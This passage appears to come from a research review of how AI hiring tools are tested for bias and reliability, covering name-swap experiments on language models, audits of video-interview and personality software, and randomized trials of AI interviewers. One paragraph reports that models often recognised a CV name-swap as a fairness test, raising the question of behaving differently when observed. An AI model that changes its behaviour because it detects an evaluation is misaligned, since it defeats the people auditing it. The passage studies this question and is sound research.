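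Vohra and Ravikiran also tested wording, which at first seemed to reverse the racial gap. They then noticed that the Black and white names had ended up on different CVs. When they compared the same CVs, the difference shrank from 0.32 points to 0.01. A name-swap test depends on putting both groups of names on the same CVs, and researchers can easily fail to do this when they rerun only part of an experiment.

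Vohra and Ravikiran mainly wanted to know whether bias depends on the type of answer a model has to give. Lukk (2026) had found that, in decisions about charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran asked five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings in hiring, lending and medical triage. They made 36 comparisons between groups, of which about two would be expected to look significant by chance. No difference was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

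Additional hiring tests showed that any penalty for Black applicants in the rankings was probably no more than 0.052 places in a list of four. Ratings for Black names were about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, so a small preference for them may remain.

But the models were allowed to rank applicants equally, which may explain part of the disagreement with Castleman and colleagues. A tie can mask a slight preference, but if a model has to choose between two identical CVs, even a very weak preference can decide the result every time. Vohra and Ravikiran deliberately left out forced choices because they regard any answer to them as arbitrary. That makes sense if the aim is to measure a model's judgement, but an employer with twenty interview slots has to break ties, and a ranker that breaks them by race or sex would harm applicants.

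Models may also behave well because they recognise the test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same CV under four names, and in 89% of cases the models later described the request as a fairness or bias test. The models ranked all four applicants equally every time, but they did the same when the CVs differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that they were hiding a racial preference. When the researchers disguised the test by mixing CVs of different quality, the models volunteered the fairness or bias description only 2% of the time, and there was still no significant racial gap.

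The order of the CVs had a bigger effect than race in some of these experiments. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the first applicant in a list of four gained 0.11 places. In standardised terms, this was about twice the largest difference between racial groups, though the gap between the two effects could be due to chance. Roy and colleagues found a much stronger effect that favoured the later CV. They tested four models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs in India, and all four chose the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second. For Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, the difference was 58%. When the stronger CV came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time.

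Castleman and colleagues randomized the order of the CVs, which keeps the effect of order from looking like racial bias in an experiment but doesn't help the applicant who happens to come first. An employer could run each comparison in both orders and treat contradictory answers as a tie, though this doubles the number of comparisons.

Yes-or-no questions can also hide differences. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, MiniMax-M3's average score for it fell from 72 to 59.5 out of 100. But when they asked the same model for a yes-or-no decision, it shortlisted both versions every time. Gao and colleagues asked only yes-or-no questions, so the smaller gaps they found might have been larger on a finer scale.

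Roy and colleagues found no significant overall difference in scores between surnames from India's constitutionally protected Scheduled Castes and Tribes and other surnames. Individual scores could still differ sharply. On one weakened CV, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78, and other examples went the opposite way. The researchers picked out these examples afterwards, so they are probably extreme, but they show that two people's scores can differ widely and arbitrarily even when the average gap is near zero.

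### Applications written by AI

Many applicants now use language models to write their applications, so the evaluating model may be reading its own work. Xu and colleagues found that models preferred CVs they had written to human-written equivalents 67–82% of the time, according to Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*

Pagan and colleagues studied what happens when everyone uses AI. They had eleven models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, using the candidates' real CVs. Nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. Because every model wrote a letter for each candidate, the researchers could compare the scores the same person received with different letters.

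When the evaluators saw only the letters, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average and those by Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.53 below. When the evaluators also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points. Some models still scored their own letters higher. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own an extra 0.22 points, but Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no such preference.

To see whether such small differences could change who gets through, the researchers ranked the candidates for each job by CV alone, split them into a stronger 25 and a weaker 25, and gave the two halves letters from different models. About two of the stronger 25 lost their places even when everyone used the same model, because adding a letter changes the scores. In the worst combination, where the stronger candidates used Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, an average of 1.8 more lost their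 places because of the choice of model, roughly doubling the number. Most combinations had a smaller effect.

The evaluators seem to have responded to style rather than to any hidden signature. They rewarded similarity between the letter and the job advertisement far more than any other feature. An applicant might get much of the same benefit by repeating the employer's phrases, which is weak evidence of ability.

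Pagan and colleagues worry that applicants who can't afford the better models will be at a disadvantage. The experiment may exaggerate this disadvantage, because the two models whose CVs ranked lowest were small ones that run on a laptop for free, and many people without a subscription would use a free online chatbot instead. An audit of impact ratios by sex and race could easily miss this kind of unfairness, because the software an applicant uses isn't a protected characteristic.

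### Newer models and commercial products

The experiments by Roy and colleagues and by Vohra and Ravikiran included models released in 2026, and neither found a significant overall effect of names. However, Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic CVs for hiring and names as their only signal of race and sex. They also mostly switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which an employer might leave on. In a small rerun with reasoning on, the racial difference in ratings shrank further.

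Evidence on commercial products is harder to get because outsiders often can't see which model a vendor uses or what instructions it receives. For example, researchers can learn little from a test of GPT-5 about Workday's ranking features, which applicants are challenging in court. Castleman and colleagues cite one outside evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search, by Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), as evidence of unfairness in a product in use.

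*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by staff at the recruitment company ManpowerGroup and an academic co-author. They tested a ranker they describe as "representative" of modern matching systems, using 100 artificial candidates for five jobs and adding signs of sex, age, home area, language or disability. Changes in scores and in who made the shortlist stayed within the researchers' limits. Some measures of how far candidates moved within the rankings were borderline, but one of these results came from the neutral CVs, so the added signs can't have caused it. ManpowerGroup has an interest in a good result because its industry sells similar rankers, and five jobs are too few to reassure employers in general.

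Removing bias from the ranker matters even when a person makes the final decision, because recruiters may follow its rankings. Castleman and colleagues' method also works with an employer's own job descriptions. An employer could build a few hundred pairs of CVs and run them through the product it has bought, if the vendor allows fictitious applicants.

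## Tests that changed irrelevant details

Journalists and academics have tested commercial hiring tools without the vendor's permission, usually by buying a subscription and posing as an employer. They change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the wall behind the applicant or the name on a CV, keep the rest of the application the same, and check whether the score changes.

Testers can use this method without source code or data on job performance. If an applicant's conscientiousness score rises when testers add a bookshelf behind her, at least one of the two scores is wrong, because she is the same person in both videos.

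A score can also change when the CV stays the same. *Fairness Is Not Enough* had public chatbots rate the same CVs repeatedly. For a human resources job, the ratings from a fast version of ChatGPT averaged 83.3, with a standard deviation of 2.0. With that much variation, two ratings of the same CV would differ by more than 5.5 points about one time in twenty. A tester who sees a 4-point drop after changing the font therefore learns very little about the font's effect, unless she has also scored the unchanged CV several times.

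### Retorio and the bookshelf

In February 2021 Bayerischer Rundfunk, Bavaria's public broadcaster, published a test of Retorio, a Munich start-up whose software produced a personality profile from an applicant's voice, words, gestures and facial expressions. *Blackbox Reporting* (Bayerischer Rundfunk, 2023) explains how the reporters made several hundred clips, changing one thing at a time. An actress answered interview questions in different outfits, using the same words and style each time. Video producers also digitally altered recordings of a more diverse group.

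The altered recordings are stronger evidence than the repeated performances. An actress can't repeat a performance exactly, so a slightly different smile might explain a different score. Putting a new background behind an existing recording keeps every word and smile the same.

Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports these results:

| Applicant | Change | Effect on the profile |
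|---|---|---|
| White actress | Glasses | Less conscientious |
| White actress | Headscarf | Much less neurotic |
| Asian applicant | Art or a bookshelf in the background | Much more conscientious, much less neurotic |
| Black woman | Darker picture | Less agreeable, more neurotic |

Changes to the sound had little effect, although the software supposedly also used the voice. The effect of darkening the picture suggests a possible racial bias but doesn't establish one, because darkening a whole video also makes facial expressions harder to see. The same effect could equally disadvantage anyone with a cheap webcam.

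Retorio replied that its software takes such factors into account just as a normal interview does. Employers buy this kind of software partly to avoid the effect that details like a bookshelf may well have on human interviewers. In 2024 Retorio was still advertising profiles that showed how well a person fitted a job "irrespective of gender, age & ethnicity".

Even if people with bookshelves are more conscientious on average, which would be a better defence, any applicant can add a bookshelf with a virtual background. Once enough applicants know this, a bookshelf on screen is no longer evidence of conscientiousness.

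Christoph Hohenberger, Retorio's co-founder, said he didn't know the details of the reporters' methods and that the software assists recruiters rather than filtering people out automatically. Human review limits the harm, but a recruiter who sees a low score for conscientiousness can't tell that a plain wall caused it.

In March 2025 Retorio still described its product as a tool for screening applicants. By 2026 it presented itself as a sales coaching company, though its software still analyses verbal and nonverbal signals.

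### A job interview in German

For MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found* (2021), Hilke Schellmann, a journalist at New York University, and her colleagues advertised a fake office job through two products. Curious Thing interviewed applicants by phone, and MyInterview scored recorded videos. Schellmann then applied, making a change that should have mattered a great deal.

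A tester who answered Curious Thing's automated interview in English scored 8.5 out of 9 for English competency. She then retook it, answering every question by reading aloud from a German Wikipedia article on psychometrics, and scored 6 out of 9. She repeated the German interview and got 6 again, so the score was consistent, but it can't have measured her English.

MyInterview produced a personality profile from the same German text and rated her a 73% match for the job, which put her in the top half of the applicants the journalists had recruited. Its speech recognition had transcribed the German as English words, beginning with "So humidity is desk a beat-up", and anyone who read the transcript would have noticed the problem.

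Clayton Donnelly, a psychologist working with MyInterview, said the software had based her personality traits on her voice, not on what she said. This makes the profile a little less absurd, since her voice was the same in both languages, but it also means that an applicant's words might make little difference to those traits. Fred Oswald, an organisational psychologist at Rice University, told the magazine that intonation isn't a reliable sign of personality.

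Han Xu, Curious Thing's chief technology officer, said nobody had tested the system in German before and called the result a valuable data point. A start-up can't test every language, but an English competency test should give a very low score to anyone who speaks no English.

Schellmann's result refutes any claim that the score reliably measured English, but it doesn't show how often the software went wrong. Two failures in two German interviews give a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 100% for the failure rate, and that range applies only to one speaker reading one text. Almost all applicants for an English-speaking job would answer in English. Schellmann was also deliberately looking for unusual cases, and journalists have less to publish when they find no faults.

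Showing that a tool is robust takes far more trials than showing that it isn't. If 1% of interviews went wrong, the chance of seeing no failures in 299 independent trials would be

$$(1 - 0.01)^{299} \approx 0.05$$

A tester needs about 300 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. That would be easy for a vendor with thousands of stored recordings but impossible for a journalist with one voice.

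In another video interview, Schellmann answered every question with "I love teamwork" and still got a fairly high score, as she says in Welcome to the Jungle's *Hilke Schellmann exposes the flaws in AI*. This is harder to excuse than the German result, because no foreign language was involved.

Curious Thing moved from recruitment to customer service in 2021 (Inside Small Business' *AI that gets customers talking*). It went into administration in March 2025 (InnovationAus' *Sydney voice AI startup finds buyer after collapse*), and MaxContact, a British maker of contact-centre software, bought its technology. Radancy, a US recruitment software company, bought MyInterview, which had 170 client organisations, in September 2025 (UNLEASH, 2025). Radancy now offers MyInterview's video interviews and AI screening as part of a larger platform.

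### The stability audit of Humantic AI and Crystal

Schellmann also worked on a much more systematic test. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) examined Humantic AI and Crystal, which estimate an applicant's personality from a CV or LinkedIn profile. Employers can use these tools to rank applicants by how closely they match a description of an ideal candidate.

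Both tools score the four traits in the DiSC personality model: dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. The DiSC website says the model is "not recommended for pre-employment screening". Humantic AI also scores the five traits that psychologists use more widely.

The researchers recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University, of whom 89 supplied a CV and 92 a LinkedIn profile. They paid about $3,000 for subscriptions and scored the students repeatedly between November 2020 and September 2021. Each time they changed the file format, the source of the text or the date, then measured how well the students kept their rank order, using a correlation that equals 1 when nobody changes places.

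They required at least 0.90 for every trait, a standard that the psychometricians Nunnally and Bernstein call the bare minimum for decisions about individuals. (HireVue's average retest correlation of 0.72 would also fail it.) The table gives the lowest and highest correlation among the traits:

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the CV | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
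| LinkedIn link added to the CV | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of the CV | 0.23 to 0.53 | 0.18 to 0.71 |
| Same CV, scored a month later | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Same person's LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

The file format results aren't quite comparable, because the researchers tested Crystal with PDFs and plain text but Humantic AI with PDFs and Word files. Crystal's result is still hard to defend. Two students scored about 30 for steadiness with plain text and about 60 with a PDF of the same CV, while two others scored higher with plain text. Nobody scored between 40 and 50, so a small change in the text could apparently move a person from one cluster of scores to another.

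The low correlations between scores from CVs and LinkedIn profiles are easier to excuse, because the two documents contain different information and people rewrite their profiles over several months. But both vendors let employers rank someone scored from a CV against someone scored from LinkedIn, which makes sense only if the source has little effect on the score.

When a CV contained a LinkedIn link, Humantic AI apparently ignored the CV and used the LinkedIn profile instead. It also stored the connection between the profile and any email address on the CV. When the researchers later submitted a PDF that was blank except for that address, they got the same personality scores. In one case, the software linked a student's LinkedIn profile to the email address of someone the student had listed as a reference.

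Humantic AI's range of 0.18 to 0.71 probably overstates its consistency. Of the 84 CVs in that comparison, 57 contained a LinkedIn link, so the software may have been comparing some profiles with themselves. For the 27 students whose CVs had no link, the correlations ran from −0.31 to 0.30, which is roughly what unrelated scores would produce in such a small group.

### Why low stability limits validity

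An irrelevant detail that changes a score acts like measurement error, so it lowers the limit on how strongly the score can correlate with job performance (its criterion validity). If the detail's effect is unrelated to performance and has the same variance in every version of an application, the correlation between versions serves as the reliability, $r_{xx}$, and the score's expected correlation with performance can't exceed $\sqrt{r_{xx}}$. The CV and LinkedIn versions of Crystal's dominance score had a correlation of 0.23, so an employer who uses the two interchangeably can't expect a correlation with performance above 0.48. If the employer measures performance with supervisors' ratings that have a reliability of 0.49, the limit falls to 0.34.

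These ceilings are higher than the 0.24 that HireVue's interviews achieved, so the audit doesn't prove that Crystal's scores are useless. One source might also be much better than the other. The assumption of equal variation would then fail, and scores from the better source alone could exceed the calculated ceiling. Rhea and colleagues conclude that neither tool is a valid instrument for high-stakes decisions. That conclusion depends on the 0.90 standard, but it seems fair for products that rank individuals. If scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.23 means that only about 57% of applicants in the top half by CV would also be in the top half by LinkedIn profile, compared with 50% if the names were shuffled.

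Humantic AI advertised 80–100% accuracy, and Crystal advertised 80%. Crystal based its figure on comparisons with verified profiles and on users' ratings of its accuracy. Neither company gave further details of its methods or results.

The students were also similar to one another, which tends to lower correlations. The rank order of a more varied group might have been more stable, though employers often have to choose between similar applicants too. The researchers didn't test the match scores that employers use for ranking. Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined to stay independent, and can't rule out that the company then changed its software.

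### Language models and conversational interviewers

Most newer tests examine language models in a laboratory rather than named products. Some results are encouraging. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested a language-model system that scores short written answers in a situational judgment test, which asks people how they would handle a situation. The system heavily penalised off-topic answers, and repeating long passages lowered the score on average, contrary to the findings of studies of older scoring software.

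An applicant's phrasing is less clearly irrelevant. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gave language models confident and hedged versions of interview answers and asked them to rate the answers from 1 to 5 based on clarity, relevance and depth. An employer might want a payroll clerk to sound sure of the tax rules, but would also want her to admit when she isn't sure.

*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) describes an attempt to establish in advance what counts as irrelevant. The researchers made five versions of each of 102 candidates' CVs, including a wordier one, one with AI-polished prose and one with the kind of errors a parser introduces. A program checked that each version kept the required facts and added no unsupported skills before any model scored it. Of the 510 versions, 505 passed. Without such a check,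 a vendor could object that the polished CV scored higher because it really was better.

Some newer models process sound directly, without a transcript. In *VIBE* (2026), a speaker's accent affected these models' answers least when they reviewed job candidates and most when they gave advice. On one set of recordings, the average bias score was 1.97 for reviewing candidates and 8.25 for giving advice. The set had only 24 speakers, and the voice changed along with the accent, so this test is less controlled than changing the background behind one person.

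Most tests of conversational interviewers, which ask follow-up questions in real time, have so far been informal. In September 2026, Tech Times UK's *AI Recruiter Falls for 'Chick Bongo' and 'Raccoon Protocols'* (2026) reported that one had failed to recognise an influencer's answers as gibberish. A month later, IBTimes UK's *Man Ragebaits AI Interviewer With Gibberish Answers and Almost Made It 'Cry'* (2026) covered a viral video in which a virtual recruiter's replies to gibberish became increasingly hostile, so that system probably did detect a problem.

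Such videos are weaker evidence than Schellmann's test, because she had set up the employer's account and could see the scores. An applicant sees only the conversation, and a chatbot may reply politely to nonsense and still give it a low score.

Software could also leave an interview unscored when it can't interpret it. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model can recommend advancing an applicant, rejecting them or deferring the decision. The applicants' answers are invented and contain good, bad or insufficient evidence of a skill. Each answer is worded three ways to test whether the recommendation stays the same. With a working option to defer, Curious Thing could have sent the German interview to a person instead of giving it 6 out of 9. But employers would have to check who gets deferred, since HireVue's referrals to human reviewers once differed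 between ethnic groups.

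## Experiments with real applicants and recruiters

A test with an actress in front of a bookshelf can expose a bad score, but it can't show how the software changes hiring because she isn't a real applicant. To learn that, researchers have to study real applicants and randomly assign which of them are assessed with the software.

Suppose an employer introduces recorded interviews in March and finds that the staff it hires afterwards stay longer. The interviews may have picked better people, or other jobs may have become scarce. Random assignment removes this doubt. If a computer draws lots to decide who faces software and who faces a person, the two groups will be alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else, including things nobody measured. The effect of the software is then

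$$\text{effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{software}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{person}}$$

where each $\bar{Y}$ is the average outcome for everyone assigned to that group, including those who dropped out. If researchers compare only the people who stayed, they lose much of the benefit of the lottery. Software that drove away half-hearted applicants would leave a keen group behind even if its scores were worthless.

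### Who finishes the interview

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States in spring 2024. They told all 3,296 applicants that they had passed the first stage, and randomly gave them one of three next steps:

| Next step | People invited | Share who completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Click a link to confirm interest | 667 | 85% |
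| Live interview on Zoom | 94 | 68% |
| Asynchronous interview | 2,535 | 40% |

Compared with the link, the asynchronous interview cut the number of people who continued by 53%, and the live interview cut it by 20%. Clicking a link takes seconds, so the 53% includes the effect of asking for any interview at all. For an employer who plans to interview people anyway, the relevant comparison is between asynchronous and live interviews, where the gap was 28 percentage points. Because the live group had only 94 people, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 38 points.

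Applicants seemed to mind recording themselves more than having software judge them. Telling them that AI would score the interview lowered completion by 3 percentage points, which could be chance, while asking for video instead of audio lowered it by 6. In a separate survey experiment with 606 people who had suitable skills, those shown an invitation to a recorded interview guessed that the employer had invited 35% of applicants, while those shown an invitation to a live one guessed 21%. The recorded-interview group also considered the process less fair. Their guess is sensible because a recorded interview requires very little of the employer, so an invitation is a weaker sign of interest.

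Asynchronous interviews deter the most qualified applicants about as much as they deter others, though Avery and colleagues stress the loss of the most qualified. Among people in the top tenth by CV score, 44% completed the recorded interview, compared with 40% of everyone invited. The employer ends up with far fewer candidates, whose CVs are about as strong as those of everyone invited.

Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to finish a recorded interview, although both were about equally likely to click the link. The difference between the gender gaps in clicking and finishing narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. An audit that counts only the applicants the software scored would leave out the women who gave up before being scored.

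Longer interviews may lose even more people. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025; first circulated as *Better Together*) studied a conversational AI interviewer made by micro1, a recruitment platform where two of the four authors have positions. Of 25,536 people invited to take the 30-to-40-minute interview for a junior software job, only 25% finished. Nobody in this experiment could just click a link instead, so it is unclear how many of the other 75% dropped out because of the interview, and some had probably lost interest already. Experience, education, sex and CV score together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out.

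The researchers estimate that the applicants who finished spent 4,170 hours talking to the software, while recruiters saved about 78 hours. Applicants therefore spent about 53 hours for every hour recruiters saved, and the employer has little reason to count the applicants' time.

### Recruiters and software scoring the same interviews

Avery and colleagues then had 1,019 of the completed recordings scored by both a commercial AI tool and professional recruiters from an outside firm. Four recruiters shared the work and used the same scale as the tool. They watched or listened to the answers, while the tool processed only transcripts. The paper doesn't name the tool, but it is probably HireVue's, because the customer figures and scoring method match.

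The software's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the recruiters', well below the 0.66 that HireVue's staff had found with the raters they trained themselves. The two sets of scores also produced different shortlists:

| Group | Women | Under-represented minorities (mainly Black and Hispanic) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone interviewed | 41% | 32% |
| Recruiters' top quarter | 37% | 30% |
| Software's top quarter | 52% | 37% |

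The share of women is about 15 percentage points higher on the software's list than on the recruiters' list. These shares imply that the recruiters selected women at about 0.84 times the rate for men, which meets the four-fifths rule, and that the software selected men at only about 0.65 times the rate for women, below the rule's threshold of 0.8. The difference therefore doesn't establish that the software corrected a bias among the recruiters. Nor do the ratios show which list had the better candidates. More women had dropped out, so those who remained may have been unusually strong, and the three jobs attracted different proportions of men and women.

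To find out whose scores were more accurate, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later and found about 80% of them. They report that the AI scores were generally at least twice as predictive of success in the labour market as the recruiters' scores or a commercial CV screener's. The table shows how many percentage points a candidate's chances rose with each standard deviation of extra score:

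| Score | New job or role within a year | Work found, if unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Software's interview score | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| Recruiters' interview score | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| CV screener's score | 5.4 | 4.9 |

The software does roughly twice as well as the recruiters in the first column and much better in the second, but its figures are nowhere near double the CV screener's in either. When Avery and colleagues put both interview scores into one model, the software's lead over the recruiters was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than usual. Its lead was clearer for a third outcome, holding a senior job title, which the CV screener didn't predict. But the researchers hadn't registered that outcome in advance, and a senior title partly reflects someone's career before the interview.

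The figures for a new job correspond to correlations of about 0.14 for the software and 0.08 for the recruiters. The software's correlation is nearly twice as large, but both are small. A candidate with an average software score had a 44% chance of a new job or role, and one who scored a standard deviation higher had about a 51% chance.

More importantly, a new job on LinkedIn doesn't show that someone performs well at work. This measure would count someone who stayed in a job she loved as a failure and someone who was fired twice and rehired as a success. Other employers may also have used the same software, in which case its scores would partly predict its own later decisions.

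Aka and colleagues' data suggest that getting a new job depends partly on how hard someone is looking, which is another reason for caution. Five months after their larger experiment began, 16% of the sampled applicants who hadn't finished the AI interview had a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who finished but failed and 23% of those who passed. Finishing was thus linked to a bigger difference than passing. Avery and colleagues scored only people who had finished, so this can't explain their whole result, but the keenest applicants may also have prepared the best answers.

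The recruiters' poor predictions are harder to dismiss. When all four scored the same 100 candidates, their scores correlated at 0.66. Under the standard model of measurement error, averaging the scores of any number of similar recruiters would raise the correlation with getting a new job from 0.08 to at most about 0.10. The recruiters also seemed to decide early, since their scores for later questions correlated above 0.80 with their score for the first, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the software. Their scores became less predictive as the working day went on. The study had only four recruiters, so these patterns may not be typical of the profession.

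### An AI interviewer with human judges

Software can also conduct the interview while people make the hiring decision. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) tested this with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. Applicants randomly assigned to an AI voice agent were 12% more likely to get a job offer than those assigned to a human recruiter. They were also more likely to start work and stay, and those hired were no less productive.

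The experiment took place in the Philippines in spring 2025 at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm. According to an earlier version of the paper (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), the voice agent phoned applicants, told them it was an AI, followed the recruiters' interview guide and asked follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of language and reasoning. A human recruiter reviewed the recording, transcript and test results, and decided whether to make an offer.

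So the AI gathered information but never scored anyone. The results can't support a vendor's claim that its software judges answers well.

In the 2025 version, 9.73% of applicants in the AI group got an offer, compared with 8.70% in the human group. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. These figures count everyone assigned to each group, including the 5% who ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI and the 7% whose call had technical problems.

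It is unclear why the AI group got more offers. In the transcripts, AI interviews covered more topics on average, which may have given recruiters more information. But recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted, and in the human group they were judging applicants they had interviewed themselves, so they may have been more lenient when judging from a recording. They gave AI-led interviews higher marks, mainly because they rated more applicants medium instead of low.

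Among applicants who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6% more likely to still be employed after a month. If recruiters had only lowered their standards, the extra hires would probably have left sooner. But this comparison leaves out everyone who didn't get or accept an offer, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are alike. A month is also a short time, even in an industry where up to 60% of workers leave each year.

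A third group could choose their interviewer, and 78% chose the AI. Those who chose the AI had lower test scores on average than those who chose a person. In a follow-up survey, 3.3% of respondents in the AI group reported sex discrimination, compared with 6.0% in the human group, but only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it.

The savings are uncertain too. Recruiters needed about twice as long to review an AI-led interview, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Jabarian thinks voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured jobs best (Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*). After the study, he took an unpaid advisory post at PSG, which had supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. He and Henkel had preregistered their plan.

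### Recruiters with and without an AI report

The micro1 interviewer's report rates each of an applicant's skills from "Not Familiar" to "Senior" and gives an overall score out of 100. Aka and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether the report helps recruiters choose applicants.

The first experiment used 1,108 applicants who had applied for four engineering jobs and finished the AI interview. The researchers randomly divided them between recruiters who saw only a CV with a keyword-based score and recruiters who also saw the AI report. A hiring manager who didn't know which group of recruiters had chosen each finalist then interviewed all 140. Of those chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others. The difference is 17.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 34, so the report probably helped, but it's hard to say how much.

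In the second experiment, the AI interview became a stage in hiring for the junior software job. The researchers randomly assigned 34,493 applicants to a process with or without it, and recruiters picked 35 finalists from each group. Nineteen finalists passed in the AI group and 12 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.15$). The AI group was also nearly three times as large, which gave its recruiters more good candidates to choose from. In one of the researchers' simulations, the larger pool alone added 4.5 percentage points to the pass rate.

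A hiring manager's verdict is a closer proxy for job performance than a LinkedIn profile is, but it is still based on an interview. Both the software and the manager may favor people who talk well about programming. Aka and colleagues have no data on how the people hired performed in the job.

The report did seem good at catching exaggeration. In the second experiment, the AI rated about 21% of the applicants who finished the interview "Not Familiar" with a required skill they had listed on their CV. An independent developer checked 180 skill ratings and agreed with 96% of them about whether the applicant had shown any ability. In all seven disagreements, the developer was stricter than the software.

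Recruiters chose whom to shortlist, but mostly from the software's summary. The report links to the full video and transcript, which recruiters typically don't open. They were also free to shortlist any of the 19,133 people who hadn't finished the AI interview, but in practice they didn't consider them.

### When the advice is biased

The recruiters who used the micro1 report may have been right to trust it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested what people do with advice that favours one race. They obtained usable data from 528 participants recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each participant had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for an interview. Two white men and two Black, Hispanic or Asian men all had equally good CVs, and the fifth candidate was plainly unqualified.

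Each participant did this four times, first without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how often real models had favoured white candidates, and reversed it for some participants. Severe bias meant recommending both candidates from one side and neither from the other. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant picked more white than non-white candidates:

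| Whom the AI favoured | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% | 41% |
| Neither group | 49% | 54% |
| White candidates, moderately | 75% | 70% |
| White candidates, severely | 90% | 85% |
| Non-white candidates, moderately | 25% | 23% |
| Non-white candidates, severely | 9% | 14% |

The widely quoted 90% comes from the severe condition for high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner or sales engineer. Norton (2026) attributed the figure to recruiters in the headline *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, but the participants were members of the public, most with little or no hiring experience.

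The moderate condition is more worrying. A simple way to measure the influence of advice is

$$w = \frac{p_{\text{advised}} - p_{\text{alone}}}{p_{\text{AI}} - p_{\text{alone}}}$$

where each $p$ is the chance of favouring white candidates: for people with advice, for people without it, and for the AI. If people ignore the AI, $w$ is 0, and if they move all the way to its position, $w$ is 1. For high-status jobs, severe bias towards white candidates gives a $w$ of about 0.8, so people resisted it a little. Moderate bias, where the AI favoured white candidates 74% of the time, gives a $w$ of about 1. People didn't correct it at all.

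They had little to correct it with, though. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie for anyone who didn't notice the racial pattern. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have followed it into choosing someone worse. Nor did anyone's job or business depend on the choice. Participants picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of the trials, which the researchers excluded, so some were probably not reading carefully. (Tired recruiters may not be either.)

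Distrusting the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias that matched racial stereotypes changed choices by about 4 points on average, while severe bias that contradicted them changed choices by 49. Hiring experience made no clear difference. These analyses were exploratory, so their results are tentative.

An implicit association test, which measures how quickly people connect racial groups with high or low status, may have reduced bias. Taking it before choosing candidates, instead of afterwards, moved choices about 13 points away from the stereotype. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) presents this as a 13% drop in bias. The order of the tasks had a significant effect that depended on the type of job, but none of the individual comparisons was significant,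 so this is weak evidence that a five-minute test would protect applicants.

### Whether a human decides

Employers and vendors often answer complaints about hiring software by saying that a person makes the decision, as Workday does in court. In a 2024 survey that Wilson and colleagues cite, only 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without human review. This figure doesn't measure how often reviewers disagree with the software.

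People don't always defer to software. Jabarian and Henkel cite studies in which people making radiology and fact-checking decisions gave too little weight to AI predictions, and others in which judges often overrode AI recommendations. In hiring, though, *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which even experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI tended to accept its feedback when its recommendations were inconsistent. How far people defer probably depends on how difficult the task is, how much time they have and whether they can see anything the software missed.

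Overriding the software doesn't always improve hiring. Hoffman, Kahn and Li, cited by Aka and colleagues, found that managers who overruled a job test hired people who left sooner than those the test would have selected. A reviewer improves on the software's decisions only if she has information it lacks or can spot its mistakes. A recruiter who reads only a one-page summary of an interview has less information than the software had.

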